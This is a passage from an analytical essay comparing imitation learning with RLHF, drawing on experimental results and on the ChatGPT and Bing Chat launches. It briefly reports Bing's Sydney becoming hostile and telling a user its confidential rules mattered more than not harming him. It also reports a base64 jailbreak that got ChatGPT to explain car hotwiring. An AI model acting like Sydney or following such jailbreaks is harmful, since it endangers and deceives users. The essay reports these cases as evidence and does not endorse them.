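| GPT-3 trained on the contractors' demonstrations | 73% ± 2 |

Training on T0 and FLAN, with about a million examples each, was also imitation learning, but it produced worse assistants than training on the contractors' 13,000 demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues thought one reason was that public datasets concentrate on tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and short factual answers, which made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. How close imitation comes to RLHF therefore depends heavily on whether someone has paid for demonstrations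 of the tasks customers want.

The computing power needed for RLHF would not have deterred anyone who had enough to train GPT-3. The original training of GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day). Imitation training took 4.9, and RLHF took 60, about twelve times as much.

The gap between imitation and RLHF was much wider on TruthfulQA than in the preference figures. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. At 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 gave an answer that was both true and informative 25% of the time, the imitation-trained model 27% and InstructGPT 69%. At 1.3 billion parameters, imitation scored the same 27% and RLHF 29%. So on these questions, increasing the model's size improved only the RLHF score. That would matter for a forecast made in 2022, when people expected models to keep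 growing. But the gap at 175 billion parameters shrank when the researchers added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" if unsure. With that prompt, the imitation-trained model scored 21% and InstructGPT 32%.

### Graded answers and right answers

A comparison shows a model what a worse answer looks like, which a demonstration can't do. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) asked when this extra information helps. For each task, they trained one copy of a model to imitate the better answers and another to score better answers above worse ones. They tested how well each copy could pick out good answers it had not seen. The imitation-trained copy picked the answer it gave the higher probability per token.

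Training on comparisons worked far better than imitation where quality is a matter of degree, as in writing summaries, choosing the most sensible continuation of a story, and ranking situations by how pleasant they are. The advantage often grew with model size. The two methods performed about equally where an answer is simply right or wrong. In the largest such test, comparisons barely improved on imitation. The researchers collected about 500,000 Python functions with automatic checks, had models write 100 attempts at each test function, and measured how often the top-ranked attempt passed.

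Askell and colleagues thought the reason was simple. When quality varies by degrees, an imitator must learn either from the few best examples or from many that are only fairly good, whereas on right-or-wrong tasks all correct examples are equally good. They warned that their imitation results on code might be unusually strong because the models had already been trained on a lot of Python, and they noted that other researchers had found a benefit from training on comparisons in mathematics. They did not train an assistant with reinforcement learning in these experiments, so their expectation that its performance would improve roughly in step with the reward model's accuracy was untested.

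OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams, and the RLHF-trained version averaged 74.0%. RLHF improved these scores so little that imitation could hardly have fallen behind. But open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57% of OpenAI's customers' prompts, so the gap between imitation and RLHF was widest on work that brought in much of the revenue.

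### Later tests with better imitation

These experiments bear on the options developers had between 2020 and 2023, but in most of them imitation was a baseline that nobody had tried hard to improve. In 2023 several groups took imitation more seriously. In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues trained a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without any ratings. Jiang and colleagues count this among attempts to improve imitation through better data. On 300 test prompts, people judged the model's answers at least as good as those of text-davinci-003, an RLHF-trained OpenAI model, 65% of the time, and at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time.

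This is the best published support for Christiano's view that imitation works nearly as well. But the models also differed in their original training, so the comparison isn't controlled, and counting ties in LIMA's favor makes the figures look better. Dubois, Li and colleagues controlled for the base model the same year in *AlpacaFarm*. They trained one small model from Meta by imitation and then with RLHF, and had people compare each version's answers with text-davinci-003's. People preferred the small model's answers 44% of the time after imitation and 55% after RLHF, a smaller gap than in the InstructGPT experiment.

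More recent research has not settled how close imitation learning comes to RLHF. In their 2026 survey, Jiang and colleagues write that a systematic comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning is still missing. Most laboratories use both in sequence and have little reason to test what would happen without one of them. Much of the newer work also concerns mathematics and code, where automatic checks replace human ratings.

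In *RLSR*, Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) tested whether developers can get more out of demonstrations they already have. They directly compared ordinary imitation with an alternative that used the same 100,000 examples. In the alternative, the model wrote eight answers for each example and was rewarded according to how close each answer's meaning was to the demonstration's, as measured by a separate language model. They scored the results with AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. A 7-billion-parameter model won 21.0% of comparisons after imitation, 26.3% after the alternative, and 30.7% after both in sequence.

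The alternative uses reinforcement learning but no human ratings, so it isn't RLHF. Its results suggest that part of the benefit of RLHF comes from letting a model practice on its own answers, which developers could have done without ratings. Results on other tests were mixed. With one set of demonstrations, imitation did better on a programming benchmark (65% against 57%). A different model trained on the same set fell from 33% to 23% on a test of knowledge and reasoning after imitation, but hardly changed under the alternative. Wang and colleagues also adjusted the learning rate for each model family in reinforcement learning but used a single rate for all of them in imitation, which may have put imitation at a disadvantage.

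### From a win rate to a performance gap

The formula for acceleration needs a performance gap $g$, but the experiments mostly report win rates. One can turn a win rate $W$ into a difference between scores with the same Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use:

$$r_{\text{RLHF}}-r_{\text{imitation}}=\ln\frac{W}{1-W}=\ln\frac{0.734}{0.266}\approx 1.01.$$

In the units of chess ratings this is about 176 points, where 100 points correspond to a win rate of 64%.

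We can use scores of this kind to check roughly whether imitation works "nearly as well" as RLHF. InstructGPT's 85% win rate against plain GPT-3 corresponds to a difference of 1.73. If differences add up, imitation accounts for $1.73-1.01=0.72$ of it, or about 40% of the total improvement, which is far from nearly all of it.

But the differences do not add up very well. Labelers preferred the FLAN-trained model to the imitation-trained one 29.8% of the time, a difference of $-0.86$. InstructGPT should then be 1.87 ahead of the FLAN-trained model and win 87% of the time, but it won only 78%. The 40% is therefore a loose estimate that could well be too high or too low.

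A larger difficulty is that a score has no unit of usefulness. Suppose an answer is either usable or not, and the RLHF model gives a usable answer with probability $p$, the imitation-trained model with probability $q$. Labelers always prefer a usable answer to an unusable one. When both answers are usable or both are not, they choose the RLHF model's with probability $t$, perhaps because it is longer or more polite. If the two models succeed and fail independently, then

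$$W=p(1-q)+t\,\big[pq+(1-p)(1-q)\big],\qquad g=\frac{p}{q}-1.$$

With $t=\tfrac12$, so that labelers are indifferent between equally usable answers, the first equation simplifies to $W=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(p-q)$. A win rate of 73.4% then means that RLHF raises the share of usable answers by 47 percentage points. With other values of $t$, the same win rate is compatible with almost any gap:

| Usable answers, imitation ($q$) | Usable answers, RLHF ($p$) | Preference for RLHF between equally usable answers ($t$) | Performance gap ($g$) |
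|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 50% | 94% |
| 70% | 80% | 80% | 14% |
| 80% | 80% | 84% | 0% |

These numbers are invented, except for the win rate, which every row reproduces. With the 50-week delay and the response of 0.1 from the earlier example, the three rows give accelerations of 4.7, 0.7 and 0 weeks. For 2022, a value between the first two rows seems most likely. The TruthfulQA scores show that some of the difference was in substance, and the Reddit summaries show that length also influences labelers.

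Ratings on a scale have the same problem. If only a perfect Reddit summary is useful, then the rise in top marks from 20% to 45% is a gap of 125%. If a fairly good summary is enough, the gap could be close to zero. The size of the gap depends on what a customer does with the text, which labelers don't know. A slightly better draft may be worth a great deal to someone who sends it straight to clients, but very little to someone who plans to edit it anyway.

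Raters also overlook real differences. Askell and colleagues gathered about 6,000 comparisons between models of different sizes. Ratings rose steadily with size up to 13 billion parameters but hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. The researchers did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable, and blamed the raters' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly.

Style can also mislead raters in the opposite direction. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge and programming, the training closed little or none of the gap between the base models and ChatGPT unless the training data covered the task heavily. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident,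 well-organized style but not its knowledge. Their base models were weaker than ChatGPT's, so the study is poor evidence of what imitation could do with an equally good one, but it does show how far a preference test can overstate the success of imitation.

### Rare answers that averages hide

A company may care more about the worst one in ten thousand answers than about the typical one. Suppose an imitation-trained assistant gives a disastrous answer to one request in 200 and an RLHF-trained assistant to one in 2,000. At a million requests a day, the first would give 5,000 disastrous answers and the second 500. Yet if labelers are otherwise indifferent between the two assistants, this difference changes the win rate by only about 0.2 percentage points, far less than the margin of error in the InstructGPT experiment.

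Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to record whether each answer contained violent or sexual content, gave harmful advice or insulted a protected group. Such answers were too rare to show statistically significant differences. Detecting those differences with ordinary requests takes a very large sample. Even if 1,000 answers include none of this kind, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged a similar weakness in LIMA. Its answers were typically good, but an unlucky random choice during generation or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak one.

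The evidence is mixed on whether RLHF prevents offensive answers better than imitation learning does, even though it lets labelers mark down a bad answer when they see one. On prompts chosen to provoke offensive text, labelers found the imitation-trained model in the InstructGPT experiment less toxic than GPT-3 or InstructGPT. They also liked its answers least, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was writing very short or broken replies. When researchers told the models to be biased and offensive, InstructGPT complied more readily, with an average toxicity score of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.26 for the imitation-trained model. RLHF makes a model better at whatever the ratings reward, and during training the labelers had put helpfulness to the user first and had not aimed to reward refusals.

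Habryka's doubts about example dialogues partly concerned this kind of reliability. An average win rate can't show whether he was right, even if the experiment was large and careful.

### Unequal budgets and borrowed answers

RLHF usually receives more data and compute than the imitation learning it is compared with. InstructGPT learned from contractors' demonstrations and then from rankings on 33,000 further prompts, while the imitation-trained model had only the demonstrations. If ranking the answers to one prompt takes as long as writing one good answer, the ranking budget would have paid for about 33,000 more demonstrations, bringing the total to three and a half times the original number. Nobody knows how much they would have helped. In the FLAN experiment, the reward model's scores stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, which suggests that quantity alone may not be enough. But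 those examples were of an unsuitable kind, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of adding suitable ones.

A fair test of the counterfactual would spend the same amount on RLHF and imitation learning. Using the same number of labels would be unfair to RLHF, because cheap labels are one of its advantages. An equal budget would also let the imitation team choose how to spend the money, for instance by hiring fewer but better writers. The published gaps probably overstate $g$ for this reason, though by an unknown amount.

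In many later experiments, the demonstrations came from models trained with RLHF. *AlpacaFarm* took its demonstrations from text-davinci-003, and Gudibande and colleagues took theirs from ChatGPT. This is distillation, a very cheap way to build an assistant once a good one exists. Without RLHF, there would have been no RLHF-trained model to copy. Even if a distilled model performs almost as well as its teacher, that is weak evidence of how well developers would have managed without the teacher, and it may only mean that the benefits of RLHF are easy to pass on.

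The dependence has become harder to avoid. Jiang and colleagues find that researchers increasingly take their training data from other models, especially ones that anyone can download. Most of those models were trained with some form of reinforcement learning. Even a base model may no longer be free of RLHF's influence, because recent web text contains many chatbot answers. A test in 2026 that used only human-written demonstrations could still credit imitation with what the base model had learned from RLHF-trained assistants.

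The cleanest evidence comes from the older experiments, which used demonstrations written by people. The 2020 experiment used summaries by Reddit users, and the 2022 InstructGPT experiment used demonstrations by contractors. LIMA's examples also came mainly from people, either internet forum users or the researchers. Its results are therefore more relevant to the counterfactual than those of a model trained on an RLHF model's answers, even if that model scores higher. A reward model did help select the imitation-trained GPT-3, but this contaminates the evidence much less than copying an RLHF model's answers would.

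### Imitation with more effort behind it

Without RLHF, developers would have put more effort into imitation, and several methods from the period suggest what they might have found. Askell and colleagues wrote 14 sample conversations, about 4,600 words in total, and placed them before each request to make a base model act as an assistant. They then trained the model to respond the same way without the conversations. This required no ratings and no large set of demonstrations. Raters preferred the model with the conversations to the trained one only about 53% of the time.

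*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes another approach, in which a person criticizes a model's answer in ordinary words. The model writes several revisions, a scoring function picks the one that best addresses the criticism, and the developers use the chosen revisions for imitation learning. The person does not have to write a better answer, which removes one of the main difficulties of collecting demonstrations. The approach needs a capable model. In a simple test, which was to remove offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.7% for a version with about 6.7 billion parameters and about 1% for the smaller ones. Researchers could not have used this approach in 2019, but it was a real option by 2022.

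Jiang and colleagues describe many later improvements to imitation learning, including ways to choose the most informative examples, ignore tokens the model learns nothing from, and change how much weight each token receives. The counterfactual can't automatically include all of them, because several came from researchers who treated imitation as a special case of reinforcement learning and borrowed its techniques. Those improvements might have arrived later, or not at all, if RLHF had not made reinforcement learning a standard part of language-model training.

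Better imitation would still have needed good answers to imitate. On requests that contractors can handle well, more effort could have nearly closed the gap with RLHF. It would have helped less on work that people can judge but not do, such as explaining a hard subject unusually well, and such work becomes more important as models improve. The gap measured in 2022 is therefore most reliable as an estimate for the first few months without RLHF. Over a delay of several years, the gap could have shrunk on everyday requests and grown on the hardest ones.

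## What ChatGPT and Bing Chat show about the substitutes

Labelers in an experiment pick the better of two answers, but they don't pay for them and rarely try to make a model misbehave. The public does both, so the products that OpenAI and Microsoft released in 2022 and 2023 provide evidence that the laboratory comparisons lack. This evidence is hard to interpret because each release changed several things at once.

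### Two versions of GPT-3.5

For much of 2022 OpenAI sold access to a model called text-davinci-002, and at the end of November it added text-davinci-003. Both belonged to GPT-3.5, the family of models that followed GPT-3. OpenAI had trained the older one by supervised fine-tuning and the newer one with reinforcement learning against a reward model, so comparing the two looks like a test of how much RLHF added. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons that suggested "real but modest effects", and he took this as a sign that RLHF had added little.

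The older model, text-davinci-002, is a poor stand-in for a world without human feedback, because its training needed human ratings just as RLHF does. OpenAI's index of models for researchers, since taken offline, described that training as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on samples from OpenAI's models that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Some of those samples may have come from models already trained with RLHF. The modest difference between the two products suggests, as did the best-of-$n$ results on Reddit summaries, that a developer with plenty of ratings can do without reinforcement learning. It is weak evidence about how a developer with only demonstrations would do.

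We also can't be sure that reinforcement learning caused the difference. OpenAI warned in the index that it generally used the best data available at the time, so even two models trained by the same method might have learned from different data. If text-davinci-003 was trained on better data, reinforcement learning would look more valuable than it was.

Some of the disagreement is about what "RLHF" means. Some people use the term only for reinforcement learning against a reward model, while others use it for any training on human ratings. In the broad sense, text-davinci-002 is itself an RLHF model, so comparing it with its successor can't show how much difference RLHF makes.

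According to the index, the "slightly different training method" behind the InstructGPT models that OpenAI deployed in January 2022 was also supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and top-rated samples. For ten months, OpenAI's default product was a model trained without reinforcement learning, even though its researchers had already published the RLHF version. If reinforcement learning had been worth a great deal to those customers, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to release that version sooner. The simpler method probably gave most of the benefit with much less trouble, but this is only an inference from what the company chose to sell.

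### What changed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT

ChatGPT appeared two days after text-davinci-003. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and they could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. Habryka, who credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, raised his estimate of the launch's impact by half when he read this. The figure supports his view of how much the launch mattered, but it isn't evidence about why people liked the product.

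ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 in more than RLHF, contrary to Habryka's claim that almost nothing else separated them. ChatGPT ran on a GPT-3.5 model, and Christiano pointed out that capabilities had improved significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to talk with end users instead of serving developers, and offered it through a free chat window. Each of these changes needs its own comparison.

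| What changed | Comparison that would isolate it | Nearest real comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The same further training applied to GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 |
| Training on demonstrations and top-rated samples | GPT-3.5 before and after this training | The GPT-3.5 base model and text-davinci-002 |
| Reinforcement learning | One model with and without it, using the same ratings | text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 |
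| Training for conversation | The same methods applied to dialogues and to single requests | ChatGPT's model and text-davinci-003 |
| Chat window | One model in a chat window and on a page for developers | GPT-3.5 before and after ChatGPT's launch |
| Free access | One chatbot, free to some people and sold to others | None |

Christiano thought much of the reaction to ChatGPT came from the public not knowing about earlier progress. That does not fit in the table because it was a condition of the launch, not a feature of the product. To measure its effect separately, OpenAI would have had to release the same chatbot to a public that already knew what language models could do.

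Instruction-following GPT-3.5 models had been on OpenAI's API for months before ChatGPT without becoming comparably popular. This is one good piece of evidence that the chat window and the price made ChatGPT popular, but those models had not gone through reinforcement learning. The first that had, text-davinci-003, was released only two days before ChatGPT overshadowed it, so nobody can tell how popular it would have become by itself.

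A few people who had used both systems thought the model itself had improved. One LessWrong user had found text-davinci-002's dialogue unimpressive in small, informal Turing tests, and found ChatGPT qualitatively better on the day it came out. Another, who had been using GPT-3 in the previous month, thought the two interfaces were about equally convenient and was struck by how much longer ChatGPT stayed coherent. These users already knew how to use a developer's page, so the new interface mattered less to them than to the general public. The improvement they noticed could also have come from training on dialogues, with or without reinforcement learning.

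OpenAI's staff could not explain the success either. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, said he knew the odds were against it because so many general-purpose chatbots had failed before. When Leike was asked what was making it spread, he answered, "Like, honestly, we don't understand."

To settle the dispute between Habryka and Christiano, OpenAI would have had to send half its visitors to ChatGPT and the other half, through the same free chat interface, to a GPT-3.5 model fine-tuned only on good example dialogues. Christiano expected the two to get a very similar reception. Another participant in the discussion guessed that a typical journalist or investor would have found a chatbot made from imitation and clever prompting about as impressive as ChatGPT. Habryka worried that such a chatbot would say controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano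 granted that supervised fine-tuning was worse than RLHF, but he blamed the failure of earlier chatbots mainly on their much weaker base models.

The evidence from ChatGPT alone favors Christiano. Two of the changes, the stronger base model and the open chat window, would have happened without RLHF, and the nearest test of reinforcement learning found a modest effect. But this evidence doesn't resolve Habryka's worry about control, because a chatbot that impresses most visitors can still embarrass its owner so badly that the owner takes it down. Microsoft seemed to be an example ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch.

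### Bing Chat

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. It ran on a newer OpenAI model than ChatGPT did and could search the web. Users soon found that it called itself Sydney and could turn hostile. Zvi Mowshowitz collected examples in *AI #1* (2023). In one, Sydney told a man who had posted its confidential rules on Twitter that those rules were more important than not harming him. In a long session with New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, it took what Fortune (2023) called a "dark, creepy turn". Roose admitted he had been trying to push it out of its comfort zone.

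Habryka thought this was the missing evidence. As far as he could tell, Microsoft had trained Sydney for a few months with the next best technology after RLHF, and the result was "economically unviable". If so, OpenAI's RLHF produced a product that a company could sell, and supervised training on chat transcripts did not.

He was relying on a conjecture by the writer Gwern Branwen, posted under *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* (2023), a LessWrong collection of Sydney's replies. Gwern proposed that Sydney was an early GPT-4 model that Microsoft had fine-tuned in a hurry on sample dialogues, without RLHF. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that this fitted some of his own suspicions. Gwern gave three main reasons:

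- Microsoft had little time. It wanted to launch before Google, RLHF is hard to set up, and OpenAI would probably not have shared the feedback data it had spent years collecting.
- Sydney behaved like an imitator. It repeated itself, as base models do. Its replies also grew stranger as a conversation went on, a known weakness of imitation learning, while ChatGPT tended to return to its normal manner.
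- Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's engineering work on responsible AI, had described the preparations at length without mentioning reinforcement learning. She spoke of fine-tuning, of simulated conversations with hostile users, and of automatic classification of the results.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, since Microsoft's chief executive had seen the new model in the summer of 2022, and Gwern conceded that the company might have had six months instead of two and a half. Bird's silence is also weak evidence, because many engineers use "fine-tuning" for any further training, including RLHF. Sydney's behavior is the strongest evidence of the three, but it has other possible causes. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive on the Bing team, wrote at the time that long conversations could confuse the model about who had said what, so that it predicted the user's next rude remark instead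 of replying. Once people had published Sydney's worst replies, the chatbot could also find them through web search and imitate them.

The trouble may also have begun before the February product. Microsoft told reporters that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models, which it began testing in India in late 2020. According to Fortune (2023), a user there complained on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022 that Sydney had called him "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic. If they came from one of the earlier models, the hostility may have come more from Microsoft's dialogue data or instructions than from any step missing from GPT-4's training. But Microsoft already had the new OpenAI model by that date, so the complaint may concern an early version of the February product.

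Christiano accepted Gwern's account but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought Microsoft had trained Sydney much worse than it could have with supervised fine-tuning on highly rated data. He pointed to Sydney's repetition, which did not occur in text-davinci-002 or in the early 2022 version of LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, although neither was trained with RLHF. This is a strong objection to treating Sydney as the best that imitation could do. It is weaker support for his wider case, because both examples depended on human ratings and so don't show how well a developer could do with demonstrations alone. OpenAI had used ratings to pick training samples for text-davinci-002, and Google had used them to teach LaMDA to filter and rank its own answers.

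Habryka found it plausible that poor data explained the problem, but he was skeptical. He offered to bet that Sydney would still fail in substantially more catastrophic ways than ChatGPT did if Microsoft tried to fix it with more supervised training and no RLHF. He also predicted that Microsoft would eventually have to use RLHF.

### What Microsoft and OpenAI have said since

On 1 March 2023, Parakhin announced a choice of modes for Bing Chat and said they used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Microsoft was therefore using RLHF by then at the latest, so the condition of Habryka's bet was never met. His prediction that Microsoft would turn to RLHF came true, but this is only weak evidence that nothing else would have worked. Microsoft's partner had the best RLHF team in the industry, and a company with a public embarrassment to fix will use the best method available even if a cheaper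 one would do.

Two weeks later Microsoft confirmed that Bing Chat had been running on an early version of GPT-4. Gwern added a note to his comment that his theory had "now been confirmed". But the announcement did not settle whether the launch version had gone through RLHF.

Later in 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing a chatbot based on an unfinished GPT-4, saying it would take time to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses. Jacob Roach of Digital Trends thought the warning had proved correct. Gwern read the report as further proof that Microsoft had skipped RLHF, but the newspaper's sources spoke only of "more training", which could equally mean more of the same kind of training the model had already received.

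The most direct statement contradicts Gwern. Charles Duhigg, who interviewed Microsoft executives, named RLHF in a late 2023 New Yorker article as a technique Microsoft had used on its version of GPT-4. Hundreds of workers asked the model questions and chose the better of two answers, and the model learned from hundreds of thousands of these choices. Duhigg described this as part of the safety work that followed Microsoft's first tests of GPT-4, but the article doesn't make clear how much of it came before the February launch. Gwern said he could not reconcile the article with the other evidence. He suspected that the executives were describing repairs made after the launch, and he allowed that Microsoft might have done RLHF before it, but so badly that no one noticed.

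Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, had raised the related possibility that Microsoft tried to reuse its existing RLHF training on a new base model and it didn't work. His article, which Communications of the ACM republished, added this to a list of possible explanations by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Narayanan had suggested, among other things, that Microsoft deliberately switched off a filter during the limited release to learn what could go wrong.

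The matter is still open, because Habryka's reading holds only if Microsoft launched Sydney without RLHF and did the supervised training competently. The second condition is more doubtful, since OpenAI's warning and the rush to beat Google both suggest careless work. Someone who is 75% sure of the first and, given the first, 30% sure of the second should give the reading a probability of about 22%. Bing Chat is good evidence that a hastily built chatbot on a strong base model can behave terribly, but we can infer little from it about what a careful team would have achieved with imitation learning.

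### Ordinary use and hostile use

Rare bad answers barely affect the comparison of text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, a weakness it shares with the laboratory win rates. Gwern argued that a small difference in accuracy on standard tests may be a poor guide to how profitable each model will be once hostile users get hold of it. Another participant in the discussion guessed that supervised fine-tuning is only modestly worse than RLHF at producing good answers but considerably worse at avoiding bad ones. If so, it could be a close substitute for RLHF when a user wants a recipe, but a much weaker one when a company wants to avoid bad publicity.

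A company can easily miss this in testing, as Microsoft did. Parakhin wrote that Sydney had run in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, for a year without a complaint of this type, and that the team had concentrated on accuracy, security and other known risks. He evidently did not know about the post on Microsoft's support forum. He also wrote that most conversations lasted one to three turns, while the alarming ones were much longer, so a test on typical conversations would have found almost none of this behavior.

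RLHF did not make ChatGPT safe from hostile users either. People soon found that it would explain how to hotwire a car if they wrote the request in base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Even if hostile attempts succeeded ten times as often against an imitation-trained chatbot, both chatbots would generate bad headlines once enough people tried. RLHF would reduce the number of bad headlines and perhaps make them milder. Getting car-theft advice out of ChatGPT took a deliberate trick, which makes the user look responsible, whereas some of Sydney's users had done little more than argue with it. Habryka noted that pranksters from the forum 4chan had been playing with ChatGPT for some time, with much less disastrous results.

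How much this matters depends on what an embarrassing exchange costs the company. Let a chatbot give $N$ answers a day, of which a share $u$ are usable and earn $b$ each, and let $k$ embarrassing exchanges a day become public at a cost of $c$ each. The daily profit is

$$Nub-kc.$$

In an invented example, a chatbot gives a million answers a day and earns one cent for each usable answer. With imitation training, 78% of its answers are usable and it causes 20 embarrassments a day. With RLHF, 80% are usable and it causes two embarrassments a day.

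| Cost of one embarrassment | Daily profit, imitation | Daily profit, RLHF | Advantage of RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | \$7,800 | \$8,000 | 3% |
| \$100 | \$5,800 | \$7,800 | 34% |
| \$400 | −\$200 | \$7,200 | Only the RLHF-trained chatbot is worth launching |

Every row of the table uses the same two models. A start-up with no reputation to lose might be near the top, and a large company with a search business to protect might be near the bottom. So for a cautious company, the performance gap $g$ can be very large even when labelers see hardly any difference between the models.

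But the company at the bottom of the table has cheaper remedies than RLHF. Within days of the bad publicity, Microsoft limited Bing Chat to five turns per conversation and 50 a day. Parakhin called this the fastest fix, not the best one. Suppose that in the example, a limit on length prevents 90% of the imitation-trained chatbot's embarrassments and loses 5% of its usable answers. If each embarrassment costs \$400, the chatbot's profit rises from −\$200 to \$6,610, and the advantage of RLHF falls to 9%. Christiano had said from the start that hacky techniques could do a lot to fix obvious problems. The closest substitute for RLHF in a product is imitation learning combined with limits, filters and careful instructions, so comparing only the models leaves out part of the substitute.

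Microsoft's conduct also counts against the word "unviable". It released Bing Chat despite OpenAI's warning, kept it running through the worst publicity, and gradually relaxed the limits as the model improved. Microsoft evidently accepted some embarrassment for the chance to take search traffic from Google. Habryka could fairly answer that Microsoft put up with Sydney because it knew a better-trained version was coming. Without RLHF, it would have had no such assurance, and a more cautious company might not have launched at all.

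## Estimating when others would have adopted the technique

However far imitation learning fell short of RLHF, the shortfall would have mattered only until another group used RLHF or something equally good. Nobody can observe this adoption delay, $d$, because OpenAI published its methods and every later group could read them. We can still estimate it by asking when another group would have started and how long it would have needed:

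$$d=\max\big(0,\;t_{\text{start}}+T-t_{\text{use}}\big).$$

Here $t_{\text{start}}$ is the rival's starting date, $T$ is its development time, and $t_{\text{use}}$ is the date RLHF actually came into use. If the rival would have finished before that date, the delay is zero.

The estimate of how long others would have taken to adopt the technique starts at the end of November 2022, when OpenAI began selling a model trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. If RLHF includes any training on human ratings, the estimate should start in January 2022, when models trained on top-rated samples became OpenAI's default. But under that definition, rivals would probably have finished sooner, since the simpler method is easier to build.

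### Parallel work, 2012 to 2022

Learning from preferences was an academic topic well before OpenAI took it up. In *APRIL* (2012), Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag trained agents from a person's preferences between whole runs of behavior. Their tasks were small, with at most four degrees of freedom, and their rewards were weighted sums of features they had written by hand. Christiano and colleagues scaled up this basic approach in 2017. By asking people to compare short clips instead of whole runs, they collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort.

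Reinforcement learning on text was common too. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI cite work from 2015 onward that rewarded models with automatic scores, such as how many phrases a translation shares with a reference translation. By 2018 and 2019, several groups were using human judgments to train systems for translation and dialogue. Ziegler's team took its penalty for drifting from the original model from one of these groups, led by Natasha Jaques. Another group learned rewards from people but smoothed them so that it could use ordinary supervised training.

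The closest duplicate of OpenAI's language work appeared in September 2019, the same month as the paper by Ziegler and colleagues. Böhm, Gao and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt and Bar-Ilan University trained a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 news summaries, then used it to train summarizers by reinforcement learning (*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, 2019). Their best reward model used the same Bradley–Terry formula as OpenAI's. They did not cite the 2017 paper or mention AI safety. They wanted a better reward because the standard automatic score barely distinguished good summaries from mediocre ones.

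Böhm and colleagues' summarizer averaged 2.52 on a scale from 1 to 3 in a small test with five readers and 30 articles, compared with 2.27 for the better of two existing systems. They suggested applying the idea to translation and dialogue next, but their system was still far from a general assistant. The summarizer in this test only selected sentences from the article. They trained the reward model on ratings from an existing public dataset, and kept the language model inside it fixed because they had too little data to train it further.

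Two groups then developed the same form of imitation learning at almost the same time. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) introduced FLAN, a Google model trained on 62 existing datasets rewritten as instructions. A month later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) introduced T0, from the open research collaboration BigScience. Its instructions came from 36 contributors at 24 institutions in eight countries. Sanh and colleagues described FLAN as concurrent work that used largely the same method. Wei and colleagues said that better responses to plain instructions would let language models reach a broader audience, which is as much a commercial reason as a scientific one.

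Three chatbots came closer to ChatGPT. Google trained LaMDA to filter and rank its replies using ratings of how sensible, specific, interesting and safe they were. Anthropic built an assistant in 2021 and had trained it with RLHF by April 2022. DeepMind's Sparrow, from September 2022, also used RLHF, and its labelers checked answers against a list of written rules.

| Date | Work and organization | Method | Links to OpenAI's RLHF work, its staff or safety motives |
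|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | *APRIL*, French academic group | Reinforcement learning from preferences, on small control tasks | None. OpenAI and DeepMind later built on it |
| September 2019 | Böhm and colleagues, Darmstadt and Bar-Ilan | Reward model from ratings, then reinforcement learning, for summaries | No shared authors, no citation of the 2017 paper, no stated safety motive |
| September 2021 | FLAN, Google | Imitation learning on existing datasets | Separate staff. Compared itself with GPT-3 and used no human ratings |
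| October 2021 | T0, BigScience | Imitation learning on existing datasets | Separate staff. Also compared itself with GPT-3 and used no human ratings |
| December 2021 to April 2022 | Anthropic's first assistant | Prompting and imitation, then RLHF | Founders from OpenAI, including Amodei, and strong safety motives |
| January 2022 (full description) | LaMDA, Google | Imitation learning, with ratings used to filter and rank replies | Separate staff. Grew out of Google's earlier chatbot Meena, with product safety as one aim |
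| September 2022 | Sparrow, DeepMind | RLHF with written rules | Irving, who had started OpenAI's language team, was a senior author. Safety motives |

### Which of these groups count as independent

Habryka said he would be more impressed by RLHF teams at organizations that were "not directly downstream" of Christiano's involvement. By that standard, the two RLHF assistants built outside OpenAI before ChatGPT don't count, because former OpenAI staff built Anthropic's and Sparrow's team included Irving. The groups that meet it either worked on narrow tasks or didn't use reinforcement learning. So the table gives good evidence that other people would have had the idea, but much weaker evidence that a company would have used it to build an assistant by any particular date.

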